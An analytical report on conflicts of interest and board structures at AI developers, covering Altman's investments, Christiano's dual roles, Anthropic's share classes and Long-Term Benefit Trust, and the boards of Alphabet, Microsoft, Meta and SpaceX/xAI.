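Altman holds stakes worth a total of more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to court filings that *OpenAI Report Card* cites. The largest, about $1.7 billion, is in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that has been negotiating to sell electricity to OpenAI. Altman reportedly recused himself from talks between the two companies in 2024.

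A chief executive's recusal protects a company less than an ordinary director's does. The employees who negotiate with Helion work for Altman and know he has a stake in it. Even if he never mentions the deal, they may be reluctant to reject it. A committee of directors with no stake in Helion would need to hire its own energy adviser and be willing to buy power elsewhere.

About two months after the agreements with the attorneys general, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras. Two directors, Altman and D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras, as did OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who was no longer a director. OpenAI Group's board then had seven members. If Altman and D'Angelo stayed out of the decision, the other five could approve the contract, but only Taylor among them had a background in technology. Ogunlesi, another of the five, invests in data centres and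 so had interests of his own in the market for computing power.

*OpenAI Report Card* describes these deals as a pattern of self-dealing. The stakes show conflicts of interest, but not that OpenAI paid too much or got poor chips. To establish that, someone would have to compare the terms with other suppliers' offers and find out who at OpenAI chose Cerebras. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

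### Kolter's company

The critics' list of six leaves out Kolter, who has different kinds of ties. He co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI models for weaknesses and sells protection against attacks, and he has held a research post at the engineering company Bosch. Gray Swan has tested OpenAI's models, including o1, a reasoning model from 2024.

This could affect Kolter's judgment in either direction. Stricter testing requirements would create more work for companies like Gray Swan, but a company that wants OpenAI's business has a reason not to annoy it. The conflict is fairly easy to contain, because Kolter can stay out of any decision about which outside firms test OpenAI's models. Removing him from the committee would do far more harm, since it had no other member who did research on AI safety until Christiano arrived.

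### Microsoft's and Apple's observer seats

The Foundation's two safety researchers now observe OpenAI Group's board meetings. In 2024 the observer was Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI. Having a seat made it unlikely that Microsoft would again be surprised by a decision like Altman's dismissal. It also gave a company with its own AI products a view of OpenAI's plans while competition authorities in the United States and Europe were examining the partnership.

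Apple was due to get a similar seat after it agreed to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. News reports named Phil Schiller, who ran its App Store, as the observer, but Apple never took the seat. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead. That seems better for OpenAI, because it can decide before each meeting what to tell a partner that may also be a rival.

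### Christiano's government post

News reports disagree about what job Christiano held when he joined the Foundation's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards and that he "served" as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which suggests he had left. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider article, called him the centre's head of safety.

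According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of 9 September, Christiano became a director of the Foundation only. The announcement describes him in the present tense as a Senior Tech Advisor at the centre, so he still held that post. The other title probably comes from his earlier job as head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as the centre was called until 2025. He had also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

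According to a footnote to the announcement, Christiano will, in his government role, recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Some of this was probably compulsory, because federal criminal law generally bars government employees from working on matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as directors, and the Foundation owns a large share of OpenAI Group.

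The ban on all evaluations is broader than a ban on OpenAI matters alone. That is sensible, because it keeps a director of OpenAI's parent from seeing rivals' unreleased models, but it also takes Christiano away from the work he was best known for at the centre. He could still advise on general standards for testing AI, though it isn't clear whether a standard that applied to every developer would count as an OpenAI matter.

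The footnote doesn't cover what Christiano does at OpenAI. He may remember what government tests look for and how competitors' models performed in them, and this could affect his judgment when the committee wants him to decide whether OpenAI's results are good enough. The Foundation could reduce the risk by keeping him out of discussions about rivals' abilities and about how OpenAI should prepare for government tests. Resigning from the centre would have ended the overlap, but he would still know about past tests. The case for keeping both posts looks weak now that so much government work is closed to him.

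## Anthropic's board and the trust that elects most of it

Paul Christiano was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before he took his government job or joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors, but in October 2026, weeks before the company's stock market listing, one of the four board seats it fills was empty. Its three appointees therefore made up only half of the sitting directors, and none of the three specialized in AI safety.

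### Who votes for what

Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, for the trust when it closed a funding round in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the stock would let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic wanted its directors to have a reason to weigh the public benefit against investors' returns when a decision could affect people far beyond the company.

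The founders' special share is newer. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve it in September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
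| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

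The general vote covers almost everything that goes to shareholders, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. The founders' share always carries 50.1% of that vote, so people who bought shares in the listing "generally will not be able to affect the outcome", according to the filing.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. At the offer price, each co-founder's shares are worth almost $20 billion. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but this won't reduce their voting power, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1% however few other shares they own.

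The founders can use that power only if most of them agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes split in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes, so ordinary investors would decide the matter. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days.

Founder control is common in technology. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's structure is unusual because its trust can fill most of the board with people the founders didn't choose.

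Amazon and Google, among others, hold the non-voting Class N shares. Both sell computing power to Anthropic, and Google also competes with it, so giving them votes would have created conflicts of interest over some of the company's largest contracts. This seems better than OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft, which for a time had an observer in the boardroom. If Amazon or Google sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain votes, but Class A as a whole can never have more than 49.9% of the vote.

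A supplier can have influence without votes. Anthropic needs a great deal of computing power, and few companies can provide it. If Google asked for something while negotiating a contract, Anthropic's managers would have to take the request seriously whether or not Google had a seat on the board.

### Who can overrule the trust

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who at the company can say no when its commercial interests conflict with its mission. The trust's directors can, provided they agree with one another and the trust remains in place through the dispute.

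Critics doubted the trust's power for years. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Shortly before the listing, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders agreed. loops presumed that the trust agreement, which wasn't public, let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

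According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the co-founders have been able to overrule the trust since the listing if employees support them. That would explain why employees received Class E shares, which entitle them to no money and let them vote on only a few matters. The founders' 50.1% is not enough on its own, because the trust's power to elect directors is separate from the general vote.

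During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, employees put great pressure on the board just by threatening to quit. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have a vote. If the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive, founders and staff could probably reverse the decision lawfully and within the company's own rules. The trust would be much stronger if founders or employees were divided, for example because many safety researchers thought a launch was reckless. So the trust can probably restrain the founders only when a good part of the staff is on its side.

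Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also stop company decisions. Class T stock has no vote on matters put to shareholders generally, so this power, if it exists, would have to come from another arrangement. The trustees' main power is still to replace directors.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a republished Reuters report. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover harder because a buyer has to wait several years to replace everyone. They also protect directors who are doing a bad job. If the Class T share ever passes to someone who isn't bound by Anthropic's mission, directors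 will still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose.

Planning that far ahead makes sense. Discussing OpenAI in Fortune (2026), the law professor Jesse Fried argued that a governance arrangement should be judged over decades, allowing for future leaders who are less congenial than the current ones. By that standard, Anthropic's founders have given themselves a long period of control before the trust has to work without them.

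### The directors in October 2026

The perspectives in this table are again judgments based on the directors' careers.

| Director | Chosen before the listing by | Main role or background | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Common shareholders | Chief executive; former head of research at OpenAI | Technical and safety; management |
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Common shareholders | President; former head of safety and policy at OpenAI | Safety and policy; management |
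| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders | Investor at Spark Capital | None of the four; finance |
| Reed Hastings | The trust | Co-founder of Netflix | None of the four; technology business |
| Chris Liddell | The trust | Former White House official and finance chief of Microsoft | Policy |
| Vas Narasimhan | The trust | Doctor and chief executive of Novartis | Customer; regulated industry |
| Empty seat | The trust | | |

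Hastings ran a technology company through rapid growth and sat on the boards of Microsoft and Facebook. Liddell knows how large companies manage their money and how the Trump administration makes decisions, which is useful to a company that depends on Washington's goodwill. Narasimhan has spent years getting potentially dangerous products through safety trials and regulatory approval. All three have run or helped run large organisations, so they are probably better prepared for a corporate crisis than OpenAI's directors were in 2023.

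The outside directors have much less experience building AI. Hastings trained as a computer scientist, but the board's detailed knowledge of models and their dangers comes mostly from Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run the company. An outside director who doubts Dario Amodei's account of a safety test has no colleague on the board who could check it independently.

The empty seat also leaves the trust's appointees without a majority. Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 had made them four of the seven directors, but a month later Jay Kreps, another of the trust's choices, left the board, which reduced them to three of six. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

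With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors could dismiss the chief executive on their own. With one seat vacant, the remaining three would need a vote from Razavi or one of the Amodeis, much as OpenAI's three outside directors needed Sutskever's in 2023. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could also break a tie, according to loops. The trust has the right to fill the seat but hadn't done so by early October, about five months after Kreps left. A careful search takes time, but during those months the trust had less power than its legal majority suggested.

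The general vote now fills the three other seats, so the founders can choose all three if most of them agree. Investors with preferred shares put Razavi on the board, but she now needs the founders' approval to stay. That could make her less willing to side with the trust's directors in a close vote.

### Committees and independence

The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Both know about managing risk, but neither has worked on AI safety research. A machine learning professor chairs OpenAI's equivalent, and Christiano is a member. Anthropic's committee is also so small that if one member has a conflict of interest, only the other is left to decide.

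KSL also reports that Hastings is the lead independent director. This role is useful when an executive chairs the board, as Daniela Amodei does, because the independent directors need someone to run the meetings they hold without executives. Hastings would also be a natural person for employees to approach with a serious concern about the chief executive, whereas at OpenAI in 2023, Sutskever had to decide for himself which director to trust.

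Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that handles nominations, which Anthropic can allow because it is a controlled company. Her seat matters less than it would at another company, because the trust elects its own directors. But the committee can presumably suggest candidates to the trustees, who have other jobs and may welcome a ready-made list. The trust would be more independent if it searched for candidates itself.

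Razavi is the director most likely to face a conflict over outside business opportunities. Her firm, Spark Capital, invests in young technology companies, some of which Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic could use a limited waiver to settle in advance which of these companies Spark may pursue.

### Directors who run possible customers

Narasimhan's position shows how hard it can be to separate a director's useful knowledge from a conflict of interest. He is chief executive of a drug company, and drug companies are natural customers for AI models, which can search the scientific literature, write software and help prepare documents for regulators. His job has taught him what a large, cautious buyer needs before it trusts a supplier with confidential data. But like the two bank chiefs on OpenAI's board, he has no mandate to represent customers.

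He would probably pass Nasdaq's independence test even if Novartis bought a lot from Anthropic, because the limit on a customer's payments is 5% of Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz puts that revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, and 5% of that is $840 million. Novartis is unlikely to spend that much on Anthropic's models.

The more difficult conflict concerns safety rules. Suppose the safety and risk committee must decide how strictly a new model should refuse questions about viruses. Strict refusals make it harder to build a biological weapon, but they also hinder drug researchers with legitimate questions. Narasimhan probably understands this trade-off better than any other director, but Novartis might save time and money if the committee chose looser rules.

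Recusal would be a poor remedy here because it would leave Liddell to decide alone, without the only member who knows how biologists work. The policy would affect Novartis much as it would every other drug company, and most boards wouldn't treat a general policy of this kind as a conflict. Narasimhan should instead tell the committee how the decision would affect Novartis and take part in the discussion, while the full board decides with advice from a biosecurity specialist who has no ties to the drug industry. He should stay out of decisions about Novartis's own contract and about any exemption that only a few drug companies could use.

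His position would become harder if Anthropic started developing medicines itself. He would then hear a competitor's plans, and the federal ban on interlocks might eventually force him to give up one of the posts.

Kreps's departure is harder to interpret. He co-founded Confluent, which sells software for moving data between computer systems in real time, and was its chief executive when the trust chose him in 2024. He understood how businesses connect their software, and was the strongest engineer among the directors from outside Anthropic. An outside commentator presumes he left because of a conflict of interest, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have given a public reason.

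One plausible source of conflict was IBM's agreement in December 2025 to buy Confluent, since IBM sells AI models of its own. An executive of an IBM-owned company would have been in an awkward position on the board of a competing AI developer. But Kreps could equally have left because the sale changed his plans, so his case is weak evidence for banning customers' executives from boards. If the sale was the cause, the problem came from a change in Confluent's ownership, and a rule covering only a director's ties at appointment would not have prevented it.

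Anthropic would have done well to explain why Kreps left. One sentence could have told investors whether he left because of a conflict of interest, a disagreement with the company or a new job. Those reasons have very different implications for the trust, because his departure meant that the directors it had elected were no longer a majority of those sitting on the board.

### An Anthropic executive on a customer's board

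Mike Krieger's case is the reverse. He is a co-founder of Instagram and an executive at Anthropic, and he left the board of Figma in April 2026. Figma makes software for designing apps and websites and has used Anthropic's models in its products. News reports at the time said Anthropic was preparing its own design tool.

Krieger's seat clearly helped Figma while Anthropic was only a supplier. He could tell Figma's directors what AI models would soon be able to do, and could stay out of decisions about its contract with Anthropic. Once the two companies were likely to compete, almost any discussion of Figma's products or prices could have helped Anthropic, and recusing himself from all of those discussions would have left him with little to do.

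The law might not have required Krieger to leave so soon, because sales of a new design tool would probably have been small enough at first to exempt him from the ban on interlocks. His departure was still sensible, because Figma's plans would have been valuable to Anthropic even before the tool had any sales.

Timing is the difficult part, because an executive may know for months that their company is planning a rival product and be unable to tell the other board why they should leave. Waiting until the launch means sitting through meetings with that knowledge, while leaving early may reveal the plan. A company could require its executives to give up seats on customers' boards as soon as it starts serious work on a competing product, and describe their departures neutrally. Anthropic's directors could agree to the same rule for their companies.

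### Trustees who moved on

Three trustees have left the trust for reasons connected with their other work:

- **Jason Matheny**, who heads the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023. Anthropic said this was to pre-empt conflicts with RAND's work on policy.
- **Paul Christiano** left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the government's AI Safety Institute.
- **Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar**, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 and later became an Anthropic executive. He was no longer among the trustees whom Lichtenberg listed in late October.

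Each of these men could have a conflict of interest without owning Anthropic shares. Matheny's organisation advises governments on rules that could help or hurt Anthropic, and Christiano's new employer was going to test Anthropic's models. The trust's protections against conflicts focus on money, so ties like these would be easy to overlook.

Resignation makes more sense for a trustee with a conflict of interest than for most directors with one. A director deals with dozens of subjects and can stay out of a few. A trustee's main job is to choose and remove Anthropic's directors, so a trustee whose other work depends on how Anthropic fares would have to sit out almost every decision.

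The trust doesn't seem to have applied Matheny's reason consistently, though. Richard Fontaine, a current trustee, runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that also publishes research on AI policy. Its work might be less likely to affect Anthropic than RAND's, or the two men might have different standards. The trust could clear this up by publishing a policy on trustees' outside work.

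Cuéllar's move raises a different problem. Trustees are supposed to judge Anthropic's leaders from outside, and a trustee who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient. There is no evidence that Cuéllar was, and Anthropic may simply have been impressed by his work. When he joined the trust, its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, praised his background in law, governance and international affairs, which would be just as useful to management. But the other trustees have now seen that serving on the trust can lead to a senior post at one of the world's most valuable companies. A waiting period of about two years before a trustee could work for Anthropic would remove most of the temptation.

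Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This keeps the founders and investors from choosing them, but it also means nobody outside the trust can easily correct a run of poor choices. Each departure matters more as a result, because the remaining trustees decide what kind of expertise to replace.

### The shortage of AI safety specialists

Christiano and Matheny were the trustees with the deepest knowledge of AI risk, and their successors have mostly had other strengths. In October 2026 the trust had four members:

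- Shah, its chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Fontaine once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in June, led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

The registration statement says the trustees are meant to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four current trustees cover the last three fields well, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

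The board has also had no outside director from the field of AI safety since May 2024, when Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, left as Kreps joined. This is surprising, because Dario Amodei and his colleagues founded the company largely out of concern about AI's dangers, and it can probably recruit almost any safety researcher it wants.

There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's choices. Trustees pick directors and advise the company's leaders rather than test models, and experience running institutions under pressure helps with that. When the trust appointed Bernanke, Anthropic highlighted his handling of the financial crisis. Deciding how to act on incomplete information during a crisis may be closer to what the trust will face than reading a technical paper. Public figures are also harder to push aside. If Bernanke resigned in protest,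 it would make front pages around the world, whereas few people outside the field would recognise a leading alignment researcher's name.

The trustees' standing will matter more now that the company is listed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put growing pressure on Anthropic's unusual structure. Investors who paid $83 a share can't outvote the founders, but they may complain loudly if the directors the trust elected hold back a profitable model.

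Anthropic also employs many safety researchers, but they depend on Dario Amodei for their jobs, which weakens any argument that the board doesn't need another. Outside evaluators could give the board a more independent view, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic intends to embed some in the company.

But evaluators can't vote on board decisions. The trust could deal with much of the problem by filling its empty board seat with an AI safety researcher who has no shares in a developer and no plans to work for one. The trust would again have chosen most of the sitting directors, and Narasimhan and Liddell would have a colleague who could question test results. Christiano would have been an obvious candidate, but he is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic already employs many of the other people who might qualify.

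## The boards of Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI compared

Anthropic's outside directors include no AI safety specialist. At its largest rivals, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, no director appears to have worked on AI safety either. SpaceX is included because it bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, in February 2026. At three of these four rivals, directors also depend on one or two founders for their seats.

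### Who elects the directors

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote, its Class B shares ten and its Class C shares none. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes. Together they can elect the whole board, but neither can alone. A director who fell out with one founder could therefore be re-elected with the support of the other and about half of the remaining votes.

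Directors of Meta and SpaceX have no such protection. Mark Zuckerberg has more than 61% of Meta's votes and 14% of the economic interest, according to a shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. At SpaceX, Class B shares elect a majority of the directors, and all shares together elect the rest. Musk holds enough votes to decide every seat, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chair or director. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), pension fund overseers complained that Musk could be fired only with his own vote.

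Microsoft is the exception, since no founder controls its elections.

### What the directors know

**Alphabet's** board has ten directors and the deepest technical knowledge of the four. Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, all ran Google's products or engineering. The chair, John Hennessy, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, uses AI to design enzymes. Martin Chávez was Goldman Sachs' chief information officer. The others are the investors John Doerr and Ram Shriram, the former Federal Reserve vice chair Roger Ferguson, and Robin Washington, president of the software company Salesforce.

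**Microsoft** has 13 directors until its annual meeting on 8 December. *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Reid Hoffman and Hugh Johnston are leaving and that Collison, president of the payments company Stripe, has been nominated. Emma Walmsley then withdrew too, which will leave 11 directors, ten of them independent, according to *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人* (凤凰网, 2026). The nominees know far more about finance than about AI. They include Walmart's finance chief, a former finance chief of Citigroup, the head of Wells Fargo and a former head of the accounting firm EY. Apart from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, only Collison has much background in software.

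**Meta** nominated twelve directors for election in May 2026, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026). They include Zuckerberg and Tony Xu, the chief executive of the delivery company DoorDash. Dina Powell McCormick, a former deputy national security adviser, joined the board in 2025 and left within a year to join Meta's management. Meta (2026) told its shareholders that she now co-leads its computing effort.

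**SpaceX** has nine directors, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*. Three are executives: Musk, Gwynne Shotwell and Bret Johnsen. Randy Glein, Steve Jurvetson, Luke Nosek, Ira Ehrenpreis and Antonio Gracias are investors, and Donald Harrison is an executive at Google. Shotwell has spent years launching crewed rockets, so the board knows something about hazardous technology. But most of the directors joined to oversee a rocket company, and they now also oversee a frontier AI developer.

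### Which committee oversees AI risk

Alphabet's full board oversees AI strategy and risk, with help from three committees. The most important is the Risk and Compliance Committee, which was set up in October 2025 and met once that year. It can investigate any matter, with full access to the company's records and employees, and can hire advisers without management's consent. However, its listed duties don't include approving model releases, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block. Its three members, Ferguson, Chávez and Washington, also make up the entire audit committee, which met 13 times in 2025. They may struggle to find time for AI, and none of them is an AI researcher.

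In 2026 some shareholders asked Alphabet to define its board's oversight of AI more clearly. ICCR (2026), a coalition of religious and other investors, objected that Alphabet had removed a reference to human and civil rights from a committee's charter. Alphabet answered that broad charters keep its committees "nimble and flexible". That is true, but when a risk could belong to the full board or any of three committees, each may assume that another is looking at it. Naming one committee to review safety tests would burden Alphabet very little. Page and Brin could defeat the shareholders' proposal by themselves.

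Microsoft assigns oversight of its responsible AI programme to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Microsoft's *Board Committees* lists Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary, as the committee's chair. She has the right background for dealing with regulators, but not for judging a disputed test result.

Meta created a risk and strategy committee in 2025, which seems the natural committee to oversee AI risk. Combining risk and strategy could help, because the same directors would hear the arguments for and against a product. Nasdaq's rules don't require SpaceX to give any committee responsibility for AI.

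### Musk's companies

Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chair. He also runs Tesla, which develops AI for cars and robots. The two companies compete for engineers, chips and money.

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it hired several engineers from Tesla. Emails that became public in June 2024 showed that he had told Nvidia to send his other companies thousands of AI chips meant for Tesla. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to use them yet. That may have been true, but he was deciding for both Tesla and the companies that got the chips.

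Tesla shareholders sued Musk and the company's directors in Delaware that month. They argued that xAI was an opportunity belonging to Tesla, and asked the court to make Musk hand over his xAI shares. Loft won the same remedy in the Pepsi-Cola case. The shareholders' best evidence was probably Musk's statement in January 2024 that he would rather build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes, which suggests he thought Tesla could build them. In Musk's favour, a chatbot is quite different from driving software, and Tesla might not have wanted to fund xAI's large losses.

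The approvals for moving money between Musk's companies have been weak. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders held an advisory vote on investing in xAI. About 1.06 billion shares were in favour and 916 million against, but 473 million abstained, so supporters fell short of half. Tesla still announced a $2 billion investment in January 2026.

Days later SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web (2026). Musk controlled both companies. At those values, xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company. If xAI was really worth $150 billion, that fifth was worth $230 billion (a fifth of $1.15 trillion), and xAI's owners gained $80 billion at the expense of SpaceX's other shareholders. Nobody has shown that the price was wrong, but when one person can set the price for both sides, it needs an independent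 check.

Shareholders may also struggle to get a court to review deals between SpaceX and its controlling shareholder. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rules on such deals don't apply. Texas lets listed companies bar shareholders with less than 3% of the shares from suing on the company's behalf. If the company is worth $1.25 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $37.5 billion.

SpaceX's merger with xAI moved one conflict of interest inside SpaceX. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025. Because SpaceX now earns that money and also bears xAI's losses, its board can properly weigh renting chips to a rival against using them to train its own models, and it needs directors who understand both businesses.

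Tesla remains separate from SpaceX, and few SpaceX directors could negotiate with it at arm's length. Shotwell and Johnsen work for Musk, Ehrenpreis sits on both boards, and Jurvetson and Gracias are former Tesla directors. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* notes that Gracias also founded Valor Equity Partners, one of SpaceX's top investors. That leaves Glein, Nosek and Harrison to negotiate with Tesla.

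Harrison has a different problem, because Google competes with xAI. He was already a Google executive on the board of a rocket company in which Google had invested, and the merger means he could now hear a rival AI developer's plans. Alphabet doesn't list Harrison among its executive officers, so he may fall outside the federal ban on interlocks. Google would still be at risk, because the antitrust agencies take the view that a company can't place an agent on a competitor's board. If the merger made the arrangement unlawful, the one-year grace period would end on 2 February 2027. Harrison would do better to leave before then, since recusing himself from everything involving AI would exclude him from much of the board's work.

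### Hoffman at Microsoft

Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director since 2017, left OpenAI's board in 2023 because of his AI investments. He stayed on Microsoft's board, although he had co-founded Inflection AI in 2022 and Microsoft was developing its own chatbots.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff. It also reportedly agreed to pay about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Hoffman was a director of both companies, and his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in Inflection. The payment reportedly let Inflection's investors recover their money with a modest profit, which they might not have done if the staff had left without the payment.

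Hoffman could stay out of Microsoft's vote on that deal. It would have been much harder to separate him from the earlier discussions about whether Microsoft should build more of its own models, buy a start-up or keep relying on OpenAI, since each choice affected what Inflection was worth. A useful rule would exclude directors from such discussions once the company starts considering their start-ups as suppliers or sources of staff. The UK's competition authority cleared the deal in September 2024, but it examined the effect on competition, not whether Microsoft had overpaid a company linked to its own director.

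In 2025 Hoffman co-founded Manas AI, a drug discovery company that uses Microsoft's cloud services. This conflict is easier to manage because Manas is a tiny customer and Hoffman can stay out of decisions about its contract.

On 2 June 2026 Hoffman told Microsoft that he wouldn't stand for re-election, and he remains a director until the annual meeting. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026) states that his decision wasn't due to any disagreement with management, which leaves open whether his investments were a factor.

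Microsoft's board will still have ties to the industry after he leaves. Stripe works with OpenAI on purchases inside ChatGPT, and Collison's brother Patrick, Stripe's chief executive, joined Meta's board in 2025. While both serve, two people who run Stripe together will advise competing AI developers. The ban on interlocks applies to one person with two posts, and nothing suggests that Stripe sent either brother to represent it. Microsoft and Meta should still ask the brothers not to discuss either board's AI plans with each other.

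### Google's 2019 ethics council

Google once tried to get outside advice on AI without giving anyone a board seat. On 26 March 2019 it announced an eight-member council to consider ethical issues such as facial recognition. The members included academics, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, then president of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, citing her views on transgender people and immigration. The academic Alessandro Acquisti declined to serve. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google abolished the council, which had never met.

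Google had wanted a range of viewpoints, but it hadn't published criteria for choosing members. Without them, it couldn't point to a particular kind of knowledge that James brought, and her critics couldn't argue that someone else would bring it better, so the dispute became about whether she was acceptable at all. Published criteria would have helped, but they might not have saved the council, because many employees would have objected to James under any rule that admitted her.

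The council was also easy to abolish. Google had planned four meetings for 2019, but because the members had no powers and no protection against dismissal, the company could end the controversy with a short statement. A voting director is harder to remove, so it is more important to agree on criteria before appointing one.

### Six boards compared

The table counts voting directors, and one person can appear in several columns. The coding rules are:

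- **Technical:** has done research in computing or AI, or has run a company's software engineering.
- **AI safety:** has worked on preventing serious harm from AI. Experience with other dangerous technologies doesn't count here.
- **Policy:** has held a senior post in government or the armed forces, or has led a developer's policy work.
- **Customer:** is an executive at an organisation that buys the developer's products, or very probably does. Investment firms don't count.
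- **Leads a customer:** is chief executive or president of such an organisation.
- **Elects the majority:** can fill more than half of the seats under the company's rules.

A range marks doubtful cases.

| Company | Directors | Technical | AI safety | Policy | Customer | Leads a customer | Elects the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 10 | 5–6 | 0 | 1–2 | 1 | 1 | Page and Brin, if they agree |
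| Microsoft (nominees for 8 December) | 11 | 1–2 | 0 | 1 | 4–5 | 3 | Shareholders as a body |
| Meta | 12 | At least 2 | 0 | At least 1 | At least 1 | At least 1 | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | 9 | 0–1 | 0 | 0–2 | 0–1 | 0–1 | Musk |
| OpenAI Group | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic (October 2026) | 6, plus an empty seat | 1–2 | 2 | 2 | 0–1 | 0–1 | Long-Term Benefit Trust, once it fills its empty seat |

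Arnold is the doubtful case in both of Alphabet's ranges, because she uses AI in her research and once co-chaired a presidential council on science. At Microsoft, the doubtful cases are Collison's technical background and Mark Mason, who is no longer Citigroup's finance chief. Most of the uncertainty in SpaceX's ranges comes from Musk. His engineering has mostly been of rockets and cars, Tesla puts xAI's chatbot in its vehicles, and he and Gracias worked on the federal government's cost-cutting drive in 2025. Anthropic's doubtful cases are Reed Hastings, who trained as a computer scientist, and Vas Narasimhan, whose company may be a customer. Meta's figures are minimums because its business customers are mostly advertisers, and almost any executive's company might advertise with it.

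These counts don't show how directors behave. OpenAI's board in November 2023 would have done well in the table, with three technical directors and two safety directors among its six members, yet management told it little and its biggest decision, to fire Sam Altman, was reversed. A count also gives a director who questions every test result the same weight as one who rarely speaks, and it treats a founder with a quarter of the votes like any other technical director.

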